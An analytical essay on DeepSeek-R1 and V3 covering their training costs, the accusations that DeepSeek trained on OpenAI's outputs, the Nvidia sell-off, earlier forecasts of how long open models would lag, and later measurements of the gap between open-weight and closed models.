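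Within those limits, the V3 figure is plausible. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, Epoch AI calculates that the training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The reported chip-hours would be enough for that even if the chips ran at only about 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI therefore thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. Outsiders can verify the model's size, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training text.

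In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the extra cost of R1 at about $1 million, more than three times what DeepSeek later reported. Epoch had assumed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model generated 65,536 answers per training step, but the true number was 512. Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's computing needs out of the January paper to hide how many chips it had. The later figures describe 512 chips running for less than 12 days, but they cover only the runs that produced the released models, not DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

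By DeepSeek's accounting, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. Saying that DeepSeek made R1 for $300,000 is misleading because R1 could not exist without V3.

Estimates of the company's total spending are hundreds of times higher. Patel and colleagues put its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, though Deccan Herald reported the server figure as $1.3 billion. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. These are one firm's estimates, and much of the supporting analysis is behind a paywall.

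The $1.6 billion figure overstates R1's cost, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips and used them for research, serving customers and financial trading, and the chips remained available for later models. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on AI is also misleading, because it compares the cost of one training run with a whole company's budget.

### A fair comparison with American models

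The fairest comparison is between the final training runs of models with similar ability, allowing for their dates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rare American figure in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, Sonnet cost four to seven times as much as V3.

The ratio is larger for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noted when V3 came out that Meta's model had used 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and seemed weaker. At $2 an hour, those chip-hours would cost about $62 million. But Meta's model is dense, so it was an expensive way to reach that level of ability.

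V3 was therefore roughly 4 to 11 times cheaper to train than comparable American models. Part of that saving was expected because V3 came later. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, which would make a late-2024 model three to four times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so an eightfold saving would be "on trend".

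Amodei had a stake in this conclusion, both as a competitor and as an advocate of tighter limits on chip exports to China, and both of his factors are rough guesses. But his main point holds even if they are somewhat wrong. V3 was impressive engineering, and its cost was close to an existing trend. His claim that it nearly matched American models seven to ten months older is much more defensible than the headlines comparing $6 million with billions.

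### Whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs

Soon after R1's release, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid customers to do. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. If the accusation were true, R1 would be weaker evidence that a second developer can reach the frontier cheaply on its own, because part of R1's ability would depend on OpenAI's spending.

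DeepSeek told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company also says that V3's base version trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. But it concedes that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

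The technical evidence mostly supports DeepSeek's account of where R1's reasoning came from. OpenAI showed o1's users only the final answer, so its service did not supply the long chains of working that R1 produces. R1-Zero's AIME score also rose fivefold during training that gave it no examples to imitate. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, told the journal's news reporter that he could not be completely sure. But he said other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked without OpenAI's data.

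DeepSeek's denial covers only the base model's text and R1's reasoning examples. About 200,000 of the fine-tuning examples were for general tasks, and many of these came from V3's existing collection. DeepSeek has not published that collection, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes text from OpenAI's models. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. That applies much more to the algorithms than to the data.

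OpenAI made its accusation formally in a memo to a US House committee on February 12, 2026. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected new, disguised methods of extracting their output. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the think tank FDD, says that, according to the memo, the copying continued through the year after R1.

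Google, Anthropic and xAI also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, as Yusuf Mahmood noted in written testimony to the same committee in April 2026. He called R1 the product of a distillation attack, citing DeepSeek's statement that it had used external data. That statement is poor evidence of distillation, since nearly every language model learns from external data.

The later accusations make it more believable that DeepSeek would use a rival's output, but they mainly concern models that came after R1. R1 certainly learned from some OpenAI output indirectly, through text on the web, and DeepSeek may also have deliberately used such output in fine-tuning. Neither is likely to explain most of R1's skill at math and programming.

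### What surprised the market

R1 quickly became popular with the public. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store and, according to TechSpot, was still there in early February. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's daily traffic had passed that of Claude and Google's Gemini. By September, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, making it the site's most popular open-weight model.

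Investors reacted on Monday, January 27, when Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The technology sites Lowyat.NET (Law, 2025) and TechSpot linked the fall to the supposed $6 million training budget. The reasoning was that if a leading model needed so few chips, American companies might be buying too many.

Yet hardly any of the relevant information was new that day. V3's chip-hours and cost had been public for a month, and Karpathy had pointed them out immediately. R1's scores, price and licence had been public for a week. Amodei wrote that V3 was "the real innovation" and what should have made people take notice. Patel and colleagues had written about DeepSeek for months and said it was not exactly news to close watchers.

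By January 27, many more people knew about the costs DeepSeek had listed in a technical report. R1 was free to try in an app, so investors could use it themselves over a weekend. It also showed users its reasoning as it worked, which o1 did not, and Amodei suspected that this was one of the main reasons for the attention.

The developer's nationality mattered too. Google's cheaper reasoning model had attracted little notice in December, but its weights were closed and no startling training cost was attached to it, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of nationality. Amodei argued that falling costs were normal, but that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate this particular reduction. Patel and colleagues, who cite some of his arguments, also thought the world took notice because the laboratory was Chinese.

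Investors who understood all this could still disagree about what it meant for Nvidia. Amodei called the fall in its share price "baffling", arguing that developers spend any savings on training better models. Patel and colleagues reported that demand for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips was already rising because of the new models. A pessimist could reply that cheaper training also helps competitors catch up, which makes the most expensive model less profitable to build and so reduces the incentive to buy chips for it.

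The $600 billion loss is a poor measure of how unexpected R1 was as a technical achievement. It reflects investors' beliefs about DeepSeek's costs, American spending plans, export policy and what other investors would do. A trader could have expected a Chinese model to match o1 that month and still have sold Nvidia's shares on January 27 because everyone else was selling.

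## Forecasts of the Chinese and open-model lag before DeepSeek-R1

In late 2024, open-weight models were usually estimated to take one to two years to match closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview, so those estimates would have been 8 to 20 months too long for reasoning models. Forecasts recorded as probabilities look more accurate. The best-documented one gave a Chinese model a 30% chance of reaching Chatbot Arena's top three within a year, and traders who doubted that a Chinese company would match OpenAI's o3 by February 2025 seem to have been right.

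### How long earlier models took to spread

Epoch AI published its estimate in November 2024, after comparing the test scores and training computation of hundreds of models released since 2018. Ben Cottier, who led the work, told Time that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives Epoch AI's range as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

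Epoch AI thought the lag gave governments and laboratories time to assess a new capability before anyone could download it. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Epoch also expected the lag to shrink rapidly, and Time suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, might help shrink it. The lag did shrink, but because of DeepSeek rather than Llama 4, which fell short of expectations.

Carlini thought the lag was longer. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being*… reproduces a question about it from his November 2024 survey. He put the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B at two years and wrote that a 24-month delay had been "fairly consistent since GPT-2 was first trained".

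By his own definition, two years was eight months too long. He counted from the day a closed model became available to a broad audience. For GPT-4 that was March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months later, in July 2024. Two years is about right only if the count starts when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, months before releasing it. GPT-2 doesn't fit the pattern either. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, held back the largest version for fear of misuse, and released that version itself in November.

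GPT-3 is the one case that supports a delay of about two years. Cottier studied it in 2022 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but kept it private and delayed publishing its results by an estimated nine months. Meta's OPT-175B was the first successful open replication of GPT-3, after 23 months. Cottier counted a model as a replication if its developer trained it from scratch with the same architecture and it scored within 2% of the original.

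Even then, researchers needed Meta's approval to download OPT-175B. Cottier was 90% confident that in mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, no clearly better model was available for anyone to download immediately. The closest was GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which was probably better than GPT-3 but also required approval. Chinese developers were therefore already near the front of open-weight AI two years before R1.

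| Closed model | Announced or released | Comparable open-weight model | Available | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | GPT-2, released by OpenAI | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |

Neither Epoch AI nor Carlini applied their lag figures to o1. A one-year lag would have put the first open-weight model to match o1 in September 2025, a 16-month lag in January 2026, and a 24-month lag in September 2026.

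Cottier's study also suggests why those dates would have been too late. The main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 was access to computing power, followed by engineering expertise. Google and DeepMind had plenty of both but were held back because they didn't realize how useful such a model would be. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do did the most to speed up the followers. In R1's case, OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, DeepSeek had a strong base model by December, and the additional training was cheap.

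Cottier was 70% confident that the leading American and British labs would publish less about their language models. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, which should have slowed imitators, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later.

R1's lag may have been slightly longer than four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on the WeirdML coding tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. The measured lag also depends on the month. Shortly before R1, o1 led the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's tests, Phi-4, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and 29 points on MATH level 5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and finds that the widest gap on record was in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched a closed model from 9.8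 months earlier.

Epoch AI's later estimate of the lag is much lower than the one year it reported in 2024. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Almost two thirds of that period came before the 2024 report, so R1 cannot explain the whole difference. The newer method averages the daily gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the older one measured how long open models took to match particular closed models. Forecasters who relied on the one-year figure might therefore have overestimated the existing lag as well as the future one.

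### The RAND forecast in detail

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by*… (2024) is the fullest record of a forecast that R1 settled. RAND, an American think tank, ran the program to collect probabilities from analysts, specialists and the public. On October 7, 2024, it asked whether a Chinese organization's model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena's overall ranking within 12 months. An organization counted as Chinese if it was headquartered in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half owned from there. The model did not need to be open-weight.

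R1 ranked third on January 23, 2025, after 108 days, and RAND resolved the question as yes. By then 88 people had made 231 forecasts, and the final crowd probability was 30%. The Brier score is

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49,

almost twice the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned. (Some sites add the squared errors for both answers, which would make it 0.98.)

The window moved forward with time, so every forecast covered 12 months. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) describes this design, which RAND's program inherited from an earlier forecasting site. When the event happens, all the forecasts whose windows include it resolve as yes together. With a fixed deadline, by contrast, a probability should usually fall as the deadline approaches, so a 30% forecast in October means something different from a 30% forecast the following August.

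The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes an example forecast from this question. On October 31, 2024, a forecaster gave a Chinese model a 4% chance over the year to October 31, 2025. The forecast expired at the end of November.

In the same record, the crowd's probability was 27% on October 31 and 24% on November 23, although DeepSeek had just released a preview of a reasoning model. The final 30% dates from three days after R1's release, so it may include some forecasters' reactions to R1 and to V3 in December. The 24% forecast is therefore a better measure of what people expected beforehand. Its Brier score is 0.58, compared with 0.92 for the person who said 4%.

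The speed of the event adds a little information. If a Chinese model had a 30% chance of reaching the top three in any year, and the chance was spread evenly over the year, the probability of its happening within 108 days was

1 − (1 − 0.30)^(108/365) ≈ 0.10.

Starting from 24%, it was 8%, so the result came early even for someone who thought it fairly likely. But nobody forecast 10%, and it would be unfair to grade the crowd on that number. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so the chance was not evenly spread. A forecast could also resolve as yes on any day but as no only after a full year, so the first results from questions like this are disproportionately yes.

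If forecasters give an event a 30% chance and it happens, that is weak evidence that they were biased. Suppose they were either well calibrated, so that such events happen 30% of the time, or underrated China, so that such events happen 60% of the time. The event is twice as likely if they underrated China, so someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally plausible should now give that one a probability of 67%. Five independent results like this would raise the odds of bias to 32 to 1. The other questions about Chinese or open models in January 2025 aren't independent, because R1 affected nearly all of them.

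The result was also close, since the question would have stayed open if R1 had ranked fourth instead of third. But a difference of one place in a popularity vote should change hardly anyone's view of Chinese AI.

### Other recorded forecasts

Some forecasters expected open models to catch up quickly. The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, ends with predictions for the coming year. According to a summary of the October 2024 edition, *A Year of Contending Forces*, Claude, Gemini and Llama had largely closed the gap with GPT-4o before o1 raised the standard again. The report still predicted that an open-source alternative would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. R1 was released about three months later, and State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts the prediction as correct.

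That grade is a little generous, because it rests on AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified, where R1 led o1 by less than a point each time, while o1 led by four points on GPQA Diamond. Still, the prediction was right about the main event and came true in a quarter of the time it allowed. It included no probability, so it has no Brier score. The report's overall record is 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so a reader could reasonably have given any one of its predictions about a 50% chance of being right. Even a 50% forecast for this event would have been more accurate than many people's expectations.

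Manifold's *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance by…* set a harder target. OpenAI had announced o3's scores on December 20, 2024, and the market would resolve yes if a major Chinese developer reported matching any one of six of those scores by February. The thresholds included 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, 96.7% on the 2024 AIME and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The developer could use unlimited computation per answer, and its own announcement was enough.

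In early January, 15 traders put the chance at 20%. R1 fell at least 16 points short on each of those three tests and about 700 rating points short on Codeforces. DeepSeek published no R1 scores for the other two tests. If no other Chinese developer met a threshold in time, the answer was no and the forecast scored 0.04. In that case, the forecast was too high, though 20% was not a confident prediction.

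The discussion under that market is more impressive than its price, because one trader nearly described R1 almost four weeks before its release. In late December, the trader noted that DeepSeek's forthcoming base model had scored 48.4% on a coding test, up from 17.8% for its predecessor. DeepSeek had already shown with its preview that it could train a reasoning model, the trader wrote, and had not yet publicly applied that training to the stronger base model. The trader thought matching o3 by the end of January was plausible but would be a rush.

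In other markets, people bet on which model would rank first in the Arena. Mousterou, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, recorded the odds on the betting site Polymarket for the top model on January 31, 2025. On January 3, bettors gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance, ChatGPT 13%, and "Other", which included every Chinese company, 2%. Mousterou thought the market was biased towards the established American companies and named DeepSeek among the probable future leaders.

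That 2% is consistent with the RAND crowd's 24% to 30% because the bettors were forecasting whether a Chinese model would be in first place within four weeks, while the crowd was forecasting whether one would reach at least third place within a year. R1 was still third on January 23.

In December 2024, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters which organization would lead the Arena in November 2025. The question had no separate option for Chinese companies, but a later version added "A Chinese organization."

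On Metaculus, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1 of*… separately for each year, and 126 people took part. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

The yes for January 1, 2025, came before R1 existed, when o1 was far ahead of every downloadable model on science and math. "Frontier" in this question therefore can't have meant equal to the best closed model on every important test. By the judges' standard, open models had reached the frontier before most people noticed DeepSeek. But the answers alone don't show whether the forecasters expected that, so they aren't evidence that the forecasts were biased in either direction.

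Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*… gave open-source models until 2027 and resolved as yes. The final forecast from 63 forecasters was 99%, but that may only mean that people updated their forecasts once the answer was obvious.

The lag is hard to predict because a forecaster who expects the frontier to move too fast will overestimate it, even if the forecast for open models is exactly right. In 2023, the personal forecast *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* reasonably predicted that open models would reach about the level of GPT-3.5 by the end of that year. But it also predicted GPT-5 or an equivalent in 2024, as big a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

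### Remarks about China that had no deadline

Many of the statements people remember as failed predictions were too vague to grade. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the dangers of AI, said on a podcast around 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Another writer held that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" to compete with the United States in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In 2025, a critic collected remarks like these and argued that people worried about AI had been confidently wrong about China and had not admitted it.

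Some of those quoted objected. Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation at the time, when only American companies were stoking the race, and that things had since got worse. The journalist Garrison Lovely said he had never claimed that China was not racing to build AGI. He had pointed out that a 793-page report from a US government commission contained no evidence for a commissioner's statement that China was.

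Both objections are fair but limited. A statement that China poses no appreciable risk now is not a forecast for 2025, although a listener could easily have taken it as one. R1 is also weak evidence about whether the Chinese government wanted a race, because a private company made the model. But it does test the belief that Chinese developers lacked the ability to catch up soon.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had thought that Chinese science avoided daring leaps but was capable of "extremely high quality world-class followup". He also thought China felt little urgency because it could catch up "a few years later". R1 fits his view of Chinese science well, since it was an excellent follow-up to o1. Lovely defended that view by arguing that neither V3 nor R1 had advanced the frontier. But R1 came only four months after o1, so Gwern's estimate of the lag was too long, at least for this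 kind of model.

A few weeks before R1, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote that Huawei's best AI chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's. R1 does not contradict this, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia chips. It was a mistake, though, to infer an equal deficit in models, and an easy one to make given Cottier's finding that computing power was the main obstacle to copying GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that companies with little computing power can make up for some of the shortfall by using what they have more efficiently, which is how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks.

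At least one executive erred in the other direction. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter in July 2024 that he expected future Llama models "to become the most advanced in the industry", as Time reported. Llama 4 did not come close, and by late 2026 Meta was selling closed models under another name.

### Whether DeepSeek's costs were on trend

About a week after R1's release, Amodei claimed that V3's cost was on trend, which is the best-known argument that nobody should have been surprised. The claim depends on his guesses that training costs fall fourfold a year and that V3's lower quality accounts for a factor of two. The fourfold guess was well above his own team's 2020 estimate that better algorithms alone were cutting the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year.

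If costs fall by a factor of r each year, the argument predicts that V3 would be cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of

2 × r^(months / 12).

With r = 4 and the age difference of 7 to 10 months that Amodei gave, the result is 4.5-fold to 6.3-fold. His figure of eightfold assumes a full year of progress. He told ChinaTalk in an interview that the American models were six months to a year older, so eightfold is the top of the range his numbers support.

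The actual saving was 3.6- to 7.2-fold, if Sonnet cost $20 million to $40 million to train. The table compares this with three possible trends.

| Yearly fall in training cost | Basis | Expected saving, same ability | Expected saving, V3 weaker by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68× | Amodei's team, 2020, algorithms only | 1.4× to 1.5× | 2.7× to 3.1× |
| 2.7× | GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 1.8× to 2.3× | 3.5× to 4.5× |
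| 4× | Amodei's guess in 2025 | 2.2× to 3.2× | 4.5× to 6.3× |
| | **V3 compared with Sonnet** | **3.6× to 7.2×** | **3.6× to 7.2×** |

Amodei's conclusion holds if he is right about two guesses, a fourfold yearly fall in training costs and a twofold allowance for quality. Together they put V3 within the expected range. Without the allowance, V3's cost implies that training was getting about 5 to 29 times cheaper per year, well above any trend he cites.

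Some independent evidence supports the allowance. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 trailed Sonnet by six points on GPQA Diamond, and on Artificial Analysis' index it only matched the older Claude 3 Opus. But V3 beat GPT-4o by nine points on GPQA Diamond, so the same allowance is harder to justify for GPT-4o, which Amodei also included in the comparison.

A Rethink Priorities estimate for GPT-3 is a useful check on the fourfold rate because it predates DeepSeek's success and comes from someone with no stake in the argument. It put the cost of the final training run at about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, a sevenfold fall, or 2.7-fold per year. The uncertainty is large, and the extremes of the study's ranges give anything from 1.5-fold to 4.7-fold per year.

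Meta had also copied GPT-3's size and amount of training text, a combination researchers had by then found to be wasteful. Cottier estimated that a better balance between the two would have cut the cost by another factor of three, for a total of about 21-fold, or 4.6-fold per year. The historical rate was therefore around 3- to 5-fold per year, so Amodei's guess of 4 is reasonable. However, much of the fall between GPT-3 and OPT-175B came from a new generation of Nvidia chips that could be up to six times more efficient. DeepSeek used a restricted version of a chip from 2022, so more of its saving had to come from engineering.

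V3 looks much less ordinary next to Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model when Meta released it five months earlier. V3 used about an eleventh of the chip-hours and apparently performed better. Amodei's fourfold yearly rate predicts only a 1.8-fold reduction over five months, and an 11-fold reduction would take nearly 21 months at that rate. Some of the difference reflects Meta's choice of a dense design. Still, a forecaster who followed open-weight models and took Meta as the standard had good reason to be surprised by V3. Knowing what Sonnet cost would have removed that reason, but in 2024 only Anthropic and its partners had that information.

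Amodei also compared V3's saving with the tenfold fall in API prices between GPT-4 and Sonnet. This comparison is weaker support because prices include profit margins and the price of output tokens fell only fourfold, from $60 to $15 per million. His argument also does not explain why DeepSeek charged 27 times less for R1 than OpenAI charged for o1, since those prices include margins too.

A larger limitation is that Amodei made the argument afterwards. Nobody seems to have published a forecast in 2024 that a model near Sonnet's level would cost $6 million to train by December. Anyone who had would still have needed a separate reason to expect a Chinese company to train one first.

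He offered a different explanation for how quickly R1 appeared. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could briefly keep up. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as the leaders spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Later measurements differ on whether it did. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds the gap was smallest around R1's release, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds it has been smaller since.

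## How far open-weight models have trailed since DeepSeek-R1

Since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, most measurements have put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The measured lag is shortest on well-known public tests and on the day a strong open model is released, and longest on private tests, whose questions developers can't study in advance. For the first half of 2026, six to eight months is probably a better estimate than the three or four in Epoch AI's headlines.

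### Epoch AI's averages and Raschka's count

Epoch AI has twice used its Capabilities Index to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones on average. In October 2025, it plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. The lag since January 2023 averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI reported this as about three months.

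For the second estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The gap was 8 points (90% interval of 7 to 11), about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The four-month figure depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". To allow for noise, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

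Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 at its release on April 20, 2026. That was above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in as few as one in 20 recalculations, the two would count as level under Epoch AI's rule, and the lag would be shorter.

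A lag of six months also fits the 8-point gap better than four months does. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes almost seven months. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores. The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is well within the first estimate's margin of error, so it doesn't show that the gap grew.

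In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, instead compared individual releases using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from the release of the first public closed model to reach its score to the release of the open model's weights.

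| Open-weight model | Weights public | First closed model to reach its score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | o1-preview | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 |

(Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows, and the dates point to the other three.)

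These lags are from days that were favorable to open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, when there was still no better open-weight model available. Epoch AI's daily averages include days like that, which is one reason they are longer than Raschka's lowest figures.

The measured lag also depends on whether the count ends when a model is announced or when its weights are released. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and scheduled the release of its weights for 12 days later, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Counting to the announcement would give a lag of 52 days instead of 64.

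Measuring the lag in days can also obscure how far ahead the frontier has moved. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the best closed score rose to 368, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag in days didn't jump, because Raschka still counted from the day in September when a closed model first reached 337.

### Why Llama 3.1 405B is both 71 days and 16 months behind

Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind closed models, while the gap is about 16 months in the comparisons used for most 2024 forecasts. Both counts end on the day Meta released the model, but they start from different closed models, shown here with their scores from Epoch AI's October 2025 data.

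| Closed model | Released | ECI | Days before Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 126 | 497 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 128.4 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 130 | 33 |

Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1, about two points above GPT-4 and just below GPT-4o. OpenAI released those two models 14 months apart, but their scores differ by only 2.4 points. When frontier scores rise that slowly, a small difference in score can move the starting date for measuring the lag by more than a year. At the pace since September 2024, a 2.4-point rise would take only two months.

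Epoch AI gives a third estimate of the lag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't score significantly higher than Llama on its index, so by its measure open models had no lag between Llama's release and OpenAI's release of o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V2, not Llama, as the first open model to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 came out about 14 months after GPT-4 and scored one point lower.

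In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 405B was the first of the open models they tested to beat the still older GPT-3.5 Turbo on an average of four tests from that period.

The length of the lag depends on the starting point. GPT-4's level of ability was available only in closed models for about 14 to 16 months. The frontier that Llama matched was 71 days old, which is the better guide to how far behind Meta was that July.

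R1's lag is almost as hard to measure. Raschka's figure of 130 days holds only if R1 matched o1-preview. On the reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 scored 12 points lower than o1-preview. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until it released an updated version in May 2025, so by that measure the lag was eight and a half months.

### Public and private tests

The most detailed study of the gap, from 2026, combines about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, o1-preview was the first closed model to reach several thresholds, on September 12, 2024, and R1 was the first open-weight model to reach them, on January 20, 2025, so each shows a lag of 4.3 months.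 If the same two models produce several lags on one benchmark, the researchers count only one of them.

Each lag is dated by when an open model caught up. Averaging by starting date would make the latest lag look too short, because of the lags that began in the past few months, only those that open models closed quickly have ended.

Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. The groups have no tests in common, so one odd benchmark can't have produced both trends, though the researchers don't call this proof. Counting only Chinese open models makes little difference after July 2024.

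Open models probably do better on public tests than on private ones because their developers train for the public tests, or fail to keep the questions out of the training data. The researchers suspect, though they call this speculation, that the lag is even longer in everyday work than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of tasks that make good tests and large closed laboratories see more of what customers need.

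But several problems could make the private figure too high. People who run private tests don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, so they often use independent hosts that promise not to store data. A badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should, and the fault can be hard to notice.

Measured lags are also subject to a winner's curse. Test scores involve some luck, and the first model to reach a given score is often one that got lucky. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky result. As a result, some lags are measured from too early a date and look longer than they are.

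Some of the private tests aren't fully private either. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and closed models have received ARC-AGI questions through their developers' services. This exposure could have helped closed models reach a given score earlier.

Where results were missing, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an untested model would probably have reached a score first. They overruled it a few times, always to keep a measurement it had rejected. Developers had also reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves, so the growth in the lag since R1 is less certain than its current size.

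### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, avoids the hosting problem by running open-weight models on cloud machines it sets up itself. It combines results using a formula like Epoch AI's but without the slope, and fits it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It weights each subject area equally. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

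CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The results DeepSeek had chosen to publish suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day before V4 Pro, 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
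|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 79% |
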